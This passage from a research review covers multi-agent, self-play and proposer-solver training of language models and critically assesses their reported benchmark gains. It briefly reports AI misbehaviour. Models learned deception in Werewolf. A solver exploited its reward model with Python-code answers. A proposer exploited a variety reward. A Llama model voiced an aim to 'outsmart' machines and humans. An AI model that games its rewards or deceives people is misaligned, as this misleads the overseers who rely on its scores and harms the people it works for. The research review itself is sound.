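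To explain the transfer, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It looked for regularities in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, because few mathematics problems call for it. These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose. But similar frequencies do not establish that a habit transferred from poker to mathematics, since splitting a problem into cases is a normal way to do mathematics.

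Other results suggest that part of the improvement was in more basic skills, such as making legal moves. Before training, the average self-play game lasted only 1.69 moves. A complete game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games probably ended with an illegal or unreadable move. On six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won 18.7% on average and the SPIRAL model 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%, so ordinary instruction training can produce most of that improvement. When Liu and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, SPIRAL raised its benchmark average by only one to two points.

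The SPIRAL model did learn something about games, however. On larger versions of the three games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, it won 36.1% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 18.4% for the model that had studied expert games. The two models were closer on the original versions, winning 47.1% and 39.1%.

### Adding a cooperative game

SPIRAL's games are all competitive, but many practical teams of agents have to cooperate. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced SPIRAL's negotiation game with a tiny version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, with two colours and eight cards. They tested the trained models on harder games related to the training ones, namely Connect Four, a larger poker game and a larger Hanabi. They started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained to reason.

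In Hanabi, both players earn a point whenever either plays a card correctly, so rewards arrive during the game. MARSHAL therefore calculates an advantage for each turn. It adds up the rewards from that turn to the end and subtracts the average of such sums for players in the same seat. If a player's rewards over five turns are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the sums from each turn onward are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. With an average of 1 for that seat, the advantages are +1, +1, 0, 0 and −1. The original group method would have given all five turns the same advantage. A drawback of MARSHAL's calculation is that late turns tend to fall below the average because few points are left to win.

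The choice of advantage calculation mattered most for cooperation. After training on the same three games, the model scored 54.3% of the normalised maximum on the small Hanabi with MARSHAL's calculation and 24.9% with SPIRAL's.

Yuan and colleagues then put the trained model into two existing multi-agent systems without further training. In MAD, agents argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In AutoGen, they work through it together. The average scores on seven mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks were:

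| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate (MAD) | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Cooperation (AutoGen) | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL does a little worse than SPIRAL when working alone and better in teams, as one would expect if it had learned something about interaction. A version trained only on the two competitive games lost 0.7 points in the debate system and 1.8 in the cooperative one. Yuan and colleagues also found fewer failures in which a debating agent ignored its partner's input or strayed from the task.

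These differences are small, and Yuan and colleagues give no error ranges from repeated training runs. Their most prominent gain, ten points on the AIME competition, is three more correct answers out of 30. The table also provides little evidence about the value of teamwork, because the single-agent scores come from different evaluation software. On one multiple-choice test, the same untrained model scores 39.8% alone and 80.7% in debate. The questions are easy algebra, so this jump may have more to do with how the software reads answers than with the debate.

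Yuan and colleagues also repeated the fixed-opponent test. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a search program became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but much worse at both versions of Hanabi. One trained against a perfect Kuhn poker player scored zero on every other game. They report this comparison only for games, so it does not test transfer to mathematics.

### Whether winning is the right reward

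A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is useless in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that this is a general problem with SPIRAL, because a win-or-lose reward reinforces such tricks as much as reasoning that would work elsewhere. They keep SPIRAL's games and its advantage for each seat, but have GPT-4 read the games and change the advantage to

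A(new) = A(game) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The score φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for abstract reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to +1 depending on whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. A win worth 0.76 becomes 0.96 if both scores are at their maximum. If both are at their minimum, it becomes −0.2, which teaches the model to avoid winning that way. Oddly, the formula multiplies the penalty for a loss by zero if the player used only game-specific tricks, but applies the full penalty if the player used abstract reasoning.

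Feng and colleagues report that STRATAGEM, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 60% on a set of AMC competition problems, compared with 50% for the base model and 45% for their own rerun of SPIRAL. However, Liu and colleagues reported 61.6% for SPIRAL on the same benchmark from the same starting model. Across the eight benchmarks shared by both papers, STRATAGEM scores higher than SPIRAL's originally published result on one, ties on one and scores slightly lower on six. Evaluation settings may differ, and the rerun was probably shorter, since Feng and colleagues put their training at about 30 GPU-hours, against roughly 200 on faster chips for SPIRAL.

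The human ratings also complicate the criticism of win-or-lose rewards. Five annotators rated how abstract each model's reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.48 for the base model, 3.24 for SPIRAL and 4.06 for STRATAGEM. SPIRAL's win-or-lose reward had therefore already made the reasoning more abstract. STRATAGEM's further increase is expected, since it rewards abstraction directly.

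### Conversation and hidden roles

Tic-tac-toe requires no conversation, so these experiments provide little evidence about persuasion or trust. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every participant in a conversation, a method they call OMAR. Their first setting was SOTOPIA, a collection of role-plays between two characters whose goals often conflict, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over apples. GPT-5 scored each character on seven criteria, including reaching its goal and maintaining the relationship, and the total was the reward.

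In conversations with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model scored moderately higher on most of these criteria. It improved more on five qualities that were not separately part of the reward, among them empathy and seeking compromise. In one exchange, it suggested a compromise of fried chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour emergent, although compromise was a fairly direct way to earn a reward that already favoured good relationships and partial success. The evaluation also relied on a GPT-5 model as the judge.

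The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. The reward depended on which side won and was reduced for players who left the game early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. They won partly by hiding their identity and misdirecting votes, so the reward encouraged deception as well as teamwork.

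A larger study from November 2026 tests more carefully how far such skills carry over. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used games for four to six players in which a majority tries to identify a hidden minority. They trained on three of these games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and kept three others (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon) for testing. Training had two stages:

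- The model first learned from the winning players' turns in 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma-3-27B.
- It then played one seat itself. Frozen copies of the model from the first stage filled its teammates' seats, and Gemma-3-27B played the other team. Each of the 180 updates used 36 starting positions, and the model played every position eight times, which makes about 52,000 games in all.

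Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemma changed as follows:

| Version | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitating winners | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After learning from its own games | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation accounts for almost half of the gain on the trained games but almost none of the gain on held-out games. The held-out gain came from reinforcement learning and was much less reliable than the last row suggests. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, the model again won 81% of the trained games, but its held-out win rate peaked at 51.4% and then fell to 38.1%, about where it had started. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8% on the held-out games. The model usually seems to have learned something general, but it could lose it again if training continued.

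Against a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate from 40.8% to 57.2% over all six games when it played for the majority. When it played for the hidden team, its win rate stayed at 37.5%, even though it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. The model apparently became better at finding hidden players in general, but the hiding skills it had learned worked mainly against Gemma.

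He and colleagues also compared this setup with self-play, in which the model controls both teams. After 40 updates, both reached about 68% on the trained games, even though the self-play model had never faced Gemma. Over longer training, training a single seat against a fixed opponent gave better and steadier results. This seems to contradict SPIRAL, where fixed opponents failed. One likely reason is that He and colleagues' model had already learned to win more than half of its games before reinforcement learning began, while Liu and colleagues' model initially lost every game against Gemini. The studies also measured different outcomes, with He and colleagues counting wins in social games and Liu and colleagues using mathematics scores.

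Across 17 games of several kinds, the trained 4B model gained 42 Elo points, mostly from games with hidden roles, and its results in bluffing and simple matrix games did not change significantly. These experiments do not show that social games improve reasoning in general. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes adding rewards for social skills such as guessing other players' roles and influencing their votes. The resulting model won between 72% and 96% of its games, depending on the opponent.

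### The random-reward objection

Spurious rewards can improve some models' mathematics, which weakens these claims of transfer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites experiments by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, a higher mathematics score after a few hundred rounds of poker is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the game.

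Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen's performance. One possibility is that clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, strengthens the model's existing habits, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code happens to work well. Another is that the model saw the test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the random-reward gain in Qwen and its absence in Llama, and attributes the gain to this contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

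A model's earlier training affects the outcome of later training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of an OLMo-2 model from slightly different points in its early training. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, so which responses happened to be rewarded cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

A model's scores may also rise because it has learned to write its answers where the grading software looks for them. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined four 7B models trained on problems with checkable answers. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, their average gain was 22.5 points under standard grading software, but only 4.0 points when Lyu regraded the same responses with a program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary text. Pooled across the comparisons, 82% of the gain came from the change of format. The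 formatting effect was close to zero on mathematics problems with free-form answers, and almost absent in a 32B model trained with another method. None of these models had trained on games, so the 82% figure can't be applied directly to SPIRAL's results, but two of SPIRAL's eight benchmarks are multiple-choice and could have the same problem.

Of the game experiments, SPIRAL best addresses these objections. Training the same model on the same game against fixed opponents did not improve its benchmark average, which would be surprising if any reward at all were enough. Gains also appear outside Qwen and are worth taking seriously, though they are often small. Octothinker, which other researchers made by training a Llama model further, gained 8.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 and scored within one point of the version trained on expert games. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues,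 where a model defends or corrects its solutions in response to critics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500.

The most direct test would have a model play the SPIRAL games against itself and assign the wins at random. Liu and colleagues do not report such a run. Their run against an opponent that moved at random comes close, but its games still had true winners, and the model faced much weaker play. Yuan and colleagues have no random-reward test either. They trained only Qwen models, as did Feng and colleagues and He and colleagues, but memorised mathematics problems cannot explain the higher win rate in Spyfall that He and colleagues found. The twelve runs by He and colleagues best show how much results vary, while SPIRAL's three seeds cover only one of its five main models.

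### What the designers fixed

Self-play removes the need for a set of solved problems, but each of these experiments depended on other choices that people made beforehand.

| System | Games and players | Reward | Preparation before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Three two-player competitive games, with one model in both seats | Win, draw or loss | None for the base models |
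| MARSHAL | Two competitive games and one cooperative game, with one model in both seats | Game points, a bonus for readable moves, −10 for unreadable ones and a preference for short responses | A model that could already reason |
| STRATAGEM | The same games as SPIRAL | Win or loss, adjusted by GPT-4's view of the reasoning | None for the base model |
| OMAR | Role-plays and Werewolf, with one model in every role and all players speaking at once | GPT-5's scores, or the winning side | Imitation of example conversations, including human experts' Werewolf games |
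| Social games | Three team games with hidden roles, with one learning seat, frozen teammates and a fixed opponent | Win or loss, with a penalty for unreadable moves | Imitation of 292 games won by other models |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRAL depends on well-designed games instead of curated problems. They chose games that exercise spatial, probabilistic and strategic reasoning, whereas *GameSmith* (2026) uses synthesised games for the same kind of self-play. Choices that look minor can matter as much as the games. When Yuan and colleagues removed the preference for short responses while training on tic-tac-toe, the model's score on the small version of Hanabi fell from 50.5% to 38.2%, largely because more of its responses ran too long.

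Open conversation needed the most support. One side wins every game of Werewolf, however badly both sides play, so a win-or-lose reward also reinforces nonsense from the winning team. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check each message for natural language and at least some reasoning. They withheld the reward for messages that failed and stopped training when too many did. They report that without the examples, the filter and early stopping, training easily broke down and the results meant little.

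## Experiments in which models write their own tasks and games

People chose every game in these experiments. SPIRAL and MARSHAL both name the supply of new games as their limiting factor, as *GameSmith* notes. A proposer-solver system gives the job of writing tasks to the model itself. It repeats a short loop:

1. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a task.
2. Another copy, the solver, attempts it several times.
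3. A verifier scores each attempt. It can be a program, a majority vote or another copy of the model.
4. The solver earns its score, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on how difficult the solver found the task.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles.

A proposer that earned points whenever the solver failed could simply write impossible tasks. Much therefore depends on how the designers reward difficulty.

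### Two formulas for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the programming language Python as the verifier. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver then sees part of this and must work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that matches a set of examples. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

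r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, have no such checker. Their proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward before any deductions is

r = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

If p is treated as a success rate, the two formulas give:

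| Attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, p never reaches 0, because even ten different answers give a p of 0.1 and a reward of 0.2. The larger problem is that p measures agreement rather than correctness. If five of the ten answers share the same mistake and the other five are all different, the question earns the full reward of 1 even if none of the answers is correct.

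Huang and colleagues made R-Zero's reward peak at a 50% success rate because the variance of the solver's reward is largest there, and this variance sets a lower limit on how much the solver has left to learn. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's true success rate. Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never solves, but in practice these tasks often get no reward because every attempt fails. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This peaks when p is about 26%, so the tasks with the highest average reward are harder in Absolute Zero than in R-Zero, but not nearly impossible.

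### Gains with a program or a vote as verifier

Absolute Zero began with a single example program, which returned its input unchanged. The system ran each new program in Python and rejected those that crashed, used certain risky packages or gave different outputs when run twice. The proposer was also shown some of its earlier tasks and told to write something different.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder this way and raised its average over coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on 57,000 curated problems and scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that version, about the same as Alibaba's instruction-tuned model at 46.7. Self-written tasks were thus a good substitute for curated ones, but not clearly better. Larger coder models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion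 parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems.

The trained models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their code, which Zhao and colleagues consider emergent. The reward did not require comments, but the code used to pre-train such models is full of them. The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and less intelligent humans.

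In R-Zero, the proposer and solver start as copies of one model, but their weights are then updated separately. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 steps against a frozen solver and writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. The same model trained on human-labelled problems averaged 50.6. Two OctoThinker models gained less, at two to three points.

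The filter made a large difference outside mathematics. The 4B model's average on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3 before training to 31.2 with the filter, but only to 26.7 without it.

### Tasks that nothing can check exactly

Most requests to language models have no answer that can be confirmed by running Python code or taking a vote. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) apply the proposer-solver loop to open-ended instructions. A separate reward model scores the solver's responses, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the average score, so the basic version is a zero-sum game.

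The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used GPT-4o to judge its responses against those of the untrained version. The trained model won 40.1% of comparisons, while a model trained on existing instructions won 40.9%. Because the judge can also declare a tie, the untrained model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself.

In some runs, however, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well but wasn't useful. They therefore added a quality score, in which a frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and the response useful. Both players receive this score. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. When they applied the method to the model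 already trained on existing instructions, its win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the quality score and fell to 40.0% without it. *CPMöbius*, from 2026, also moves away from pure competition by making the task-setter a coach that collaborates with the player.

The sample tasks became more demanding. After 500 iterations the proposer produced a question about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,000 it produced a request to design a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank. The solver's design put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times. Neither score checks responses against an outside source, so an error stated clearly and confidently can still earn a high reward.

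Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, give the scoring to the model too. One Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct plays proposer, solver and judge, and the proposer's reward is

r = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

Quality is the judge's rating of the question, difficulty is 1 minus the solver's average score, and format is 1 if the question is correctly marked. An unsolvable question with a quality of 0.2 and a difficulty of 0.9 earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.70. A clear question with a quality of 0.9 and an average solver score of 0.5 earns only slightly more, (0.9 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.80. The reward alone does little to discourage bad questions. The system also excludes questions with a quality below 0.7 from its training pool. Without this filter, the average over 22 benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 56.2, close to the untrained model's 55.3.

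The version that reached 59.9 began with 967 real questions, without their answers. A version that began with 16 questions written by the model reached 58.5, and Chen and colleagues got 57.7 from Absolute Zero on the same model. The judge is rewarded only for giving exactly one score in the required format, not for judging correctly. Yet leaving it untrained lowered the result by 2.6 points, more than leaving either of the other roles untrained, perhaps because an unreadable score disrupts the other two roles' rewards.

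### Does the proposer need to learn?

A model can write tasks without being trained to, so three of the teams ran a control in which the proposer still wrote tasks but was not trained.

| System and model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
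| Multi-Agent Evolve, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 55.3 | 57.9 | 59.9 |

The systems use different benchmarks, so figures can be compared only within a row. Training the proposer accounts for between a fifth and two thirds of the gain. The rest comes from practising on tasks that a model can write from a prompt, without proposer training, and Zhao and colleagues concede that proposer training may not be the most critical part of their system. In Absolute Zero, showing the proposer its earlier tasks raised the score more than training it did, and the score without those tasks was 43.8.

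### How long the improvement lasts

R-Zero has the best-documented collapse. The 4B model's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 in this analysis after the third round, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth, which was still higher than before training. Smaller models began to decline earlier, and one with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round.

Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause. As the questions got harder, the most common answer, which was used as the label, was less often right. GPT-4o agreed with 79% of the labels after the first round and 63% after the third. Google's Gemini, checking a separate sample, agreed with 71% after the first round, 49% after the third and 42% after the fourth.

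Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which performance starts to fall. The 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases. When one set of weights both wrote and answered the questions, performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of the labels were right. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the model that wrote the question also votes on the answer. Absolute Zero also uses one set of weights for both roles, but Python supplies the answers, so the solver's overconfidence cannot corrupt them.

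The other systems kept improving for longer, with some signs of a limit. In Absolute Zero, the 7B and 14B coder models were still improving after 200 steps on tasks similar to the training tasks, while the 3B model seemed to level off. Chen and colleagues report improvement for more than 250 steps, compared with 45 solver steps in R-Zero at the same batch size. They also warn that a poor prompt can lead the proposer to write only open-ended writing questions, which makes the model worse on most benchmarks.

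### Writing whole environments

A question tests one answer, whereas an environment responds to each action and can keep an agent busy for many turns. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have one model write complete environments as Python programs and then act in them. Each program contains the starting state, the effect of every action and the rules for scoring. For each environment the model also writes a hint, which must not give the answer away. The agent plays with and without the hint, and the difference measures what they call regret:

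regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

An easy environment has low regret because the agent does well with or without the hint, and an impossible one has low regret because the hint does not help. In one environment, the hint raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is highest when the agent always fails without the hint and always succeeds with it, but then every attempt without the hint gets the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from those attempts. For this reason, regret has a weight of only 0.4 in SPADE's reward. The other 0.6 depends on the agent's win rate without the hint, with full marks between 40% and 60%, so the larger part of the reward depends on a difficulty range that the designers chose.

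Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with two kinds of training on fixed environments, using the same number of training iterations. One used a pool that the same model had written in advance, and the other used RLVE, a set of 400 environments that people built by hand. The averages over eight benchmarks were:

| Qwen3 model | Before | Own fixed pool | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
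| 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

For the 30B model, a fixed pool of environments written by the much stronger GPT-5.5 also gave 53.0, so SPADE's advantage is unlikely to come just from better-written environments. The comparison does not match computation exactly, because SPADE also writes its environments and plays them with hints. Most of the improvement is in logic and mathematics puzzles that resemble the training games. The 30B model gained an average of about 13 points on the four sets of puzzles and about 3 on the four tests of competition mathematics, science and coding. In a separate run on tool use, its score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on the benchmark closest to its training environments and from 49.0 to 52.6 on the most distant one.

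SPADE also provides the clearest evidence on loss of variety. In each round, the model bases its environments on passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents and on a memory of earlier environments with high regret. When the researchers removed the documents, the model eventually wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. A measure of variety, which would be 1 if all environments were completely different, was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. The run without documents and a run without the memory both peaked after about 111 steps and then declined, while the full system still performed well late in its 400 steps.

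By the end, the agent was winning between 20% and 80% of the time in about a third of the environments, a larger share than at the start. The rest were still too easy, too hard or invalid. The physics environments also became less likely to state the governing formula in their opening text, with 25% doing so early on and 5% later, although the instructions to the model stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ivison that reached a similar conclusion. Without outside text, the proposer model in that study settled on a few nearly identical programs, and when the designers rewarded variety directly, it learned to exploit the reward. R-Zero penalises similar questions, and its mathematics average was 3.3 points lower without the penalty. But the penalty only compares the wording of questions in the same batch, so it cannot stop the proposer from returning to the same ideas in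 every round.

### Synthesised games with fixed scoring

SPADE checks that its game environments run, but *GameSmith*, released in October 2026, argues that this does not guarantee a correct game or a trustworthy reward. *GameSmith* keeps SPIRAL's two-player zero-sum setting and uses its three games as templates. One prompted model describes a new game and another writes its rules as code, while the code that assigns rewards and hides private information stays fixed. A model from a different family then implements the same description independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on an outcome. This produced 26 new games and, with the original three, 336 variants.

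With so many variants, each one comes up only rarely, and a running average for each game and seat, as in SPIRAL, has little to work with. *GameSmith* combines two estimates of the expected result:

baseline = (K × batch average + κ × prediction) / (K + κ)

K is the number of other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, and the prediction comes from results across all the games. If K and κ are both 4, a batch average of −0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of −0.2. A win then counts as 1.2, before a further adjustment for how good each position was.

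Self-play produced the smaller part of the gain. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned from games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself, which raised its average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Its own self-play then added 2.4 points, bringing the average to 64.9, but added only 0.2 with SPIRAL's baseline. The new games also contributed modestly. With the same amount of data from the teacher, SPIRAL's three games gave an average of 60.6 and ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8. Greater variety helped, raising the average from 59.1 to 63.5 as the number of game families increased from 4 to 23 with the amount of data held constant.

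### What remained designed, and whether the learning is open-ended

| System | What decides correctness | What else people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Three task formats, the difficulty formula, banned packages, one seed program |
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | Mathematics as the subject, the difficulty formula, the repetition penalty, the filter |
| Language Self-Play | A reward model and the frozen original model | Task templates, seven quality criteria |
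| Multi-Agent Evolve | The model as judge | Three roles, the judge's prompts, reward weights, the quality threshold, 16 or 967 seed questions |
| SPADE | Code that the model writes | The program interface, six skills to practise, the target win rate, the documents |
| GameSmith | Game rules that a model writes, with fixed scoring code | Three templates, the verification tests, the larger teacher |

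Some of these choices account for much of the gain. When Liu and colleagues cut SPADE's list of skills from six to two, the 30B model's average fell from 58.3 to 53.7, losing more than half of its improvement. Two of these papers have "zero data" in their titles, meaning the models train without a prepared set of problems, but Absolute Zero's task formats and R-Zero's request for competition-style questions still reflect a good deal of human knowledge about what is worth practising.

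Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn to predict. A finite run can fail this test, as the 41 identical mazes plainly did, but it cannot prove that a system is open-ended. R-Zero's models began to decline within a few rounds. Their feedback deteriorated, as Schaul expects in a closed system, but wrong labels do not fully explain the decline, and a loss of variety may have mattered more. Absolute Zero has reliable feedback and an endless supply of possible programs, but it is limited to programs whose output Python can check.

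The full version of SPADE comes closest, since its environments stayed varied and some remained learnable for 400 steps. Its variety seems to come mostly from the documents, which people wrote. A version that read them but had neither designer training nor the memory wrote equally varied environments, at 0.70, but its benchmark average fell almost ten points below the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues accept that the model cannot write environments more complex than it can already express.

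## Experiments that train models in fixed roles, including debate

In most of the games and proposer-solver systems described so far, each player earns its own score, but teams built for practical work often produce only one result together. One agent drafts an answer, another checks it and a third revises it, always in that order. Designers fix the jobs, and training changes how each agent does its job. The main difficulty is working out which agent was at fault when the final answer is wrong.

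### Passing credit back along a chain

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the roles of generator, verifier and refiner. The generator answers a question, the verifier criticises the answer, and the refiner reads both and writes a final version. For each training question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three revisions for each critique. This makes a tree with 27 final answers, which a program compares with the known solution.

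In one of the paper's examples, Billy wants to share 12 sodas equally among his siblings. He has two sisters and twice as many brothers, so he has six siblings and each should get 2 sodas. The generator made an algebra mistake, counted four siblings and answered 3. An untrained verifier confirmed that 12 divided by 4 is 3 and approved the answer, while a trained one recounted the siblings and corrected the answer to 2.

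To see how the credit works, suppose the wrong answer of 3 receives these critiques during training:

- The first recounts the siblings, and all three revisions are right. Its value is 3/3 = 1.
- The second approves the answer, and all three revisions are wrong. Its value is 0.
- The third says only that the number of brothers looks doubtful, and one revision in three is right. Its value is 1/3.

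The value of the generator's answer is the average of its critiques' values, (1 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 0.44. Outputs with values above 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad, so here only the first critique and the correct revisions are good.

Each agent first learns to imitate its own good outputs. The verifier and refiner then train on pairs of responses with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The verifier learns to prefer the first critique to the other two. The third critique led to both right and wrong revisions, and the refiner learns to prefer the right ones.

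If two of the third critique's revisions had been right, the generator's answer would have had a value of 5/9, or 0.56, and the generator would have learned to imitate a wrong answer. Motwani and colleagues argue that a flawed draft can still be useful if the other agents can correct it. This makes sense as long as the generator works with those agents, but learning from wrong answers could make it worse on its own.

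### How much the trained team gained

The headline improvement on MATH, a set of competition problems, is 15.66%. This is a relative figure. One untrained model giving a single answer scored 49.50%, and the trained team scored 57.25% with a majority vote over three runs. It is fairer to give every system a vote over three answers, which produces these scores in percent:

| System | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
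|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 86.75 | 75.75 | 52.50 |
| Untrained team | 87.00 | 79.00 | 53.50 |
| One model trained on good outputs | 84.75 | 78.75 | 54.00 |
| Team trained on good outputs | 86.75 | 76.00 | 53.75 |
| MALT | 90.50 | 81.50 | 57.25 |

MALT beats the best single model by 2.75 to 3.75 points. Without the vote, it scored 52.25% on MATH, the same as the single trained model without a vote. The comparison in the table also favours the team, because the team's three runs use nine responses and the single model writes only three. A debate among untrained agents that also used nine responses scored 52.00% on MATH, but Motwani and colleagues report no vote over nine answers from one trained model. The test was small too. Every average over four runs is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests about 100 questions per run and a standard error of roughly 2.5 points on MATH.

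Training the team only on good outputs barely changed its scores on the two mathematics tests and lowered its CommonsenseQA score by three points, so MALT's improvement seems to come from the pairs, which also use the failures. Pairs can sometimes help a single model too. Training the generator alone on them lowered Llama's MATH score from 52.25% to 51.25%, but raised the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Base's GSM8K score from 61.75% to 68.75%. The full Qwen team scored 71.00% without voting.

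### One score for the whole team

A tree grows quickly with the number of steps, and a chain of five would need 243 final answers per question. MAGRPO, which Shuo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no tree. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes how the team attempts a task several times, each attempt gets one team reward, and every agent learns from the same group-relative advantage. According to *History Matters* (2026), the method was designed for writing and coding tasks that take several turns.

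Suppose a coder and a tester make four attempts at a program and two of them succeed. Each agent gets an advantage of +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. If the coder wrote a correct program in one successful attempt while the tester wrote useless tests, training still makes those tests more likely. Such errors should average out over many attempts, but this takes more data.

Comparing attempts is also harder in a team. The original group method compares responses to the same prompt. But a tester responds to whatever the coder has just written, so after a few messages the attempts have different prompts, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out. An attempt may then score well because its agents faced an easier situation. MALT avoids this problem by comparing critiques only when they respond to the same answer.

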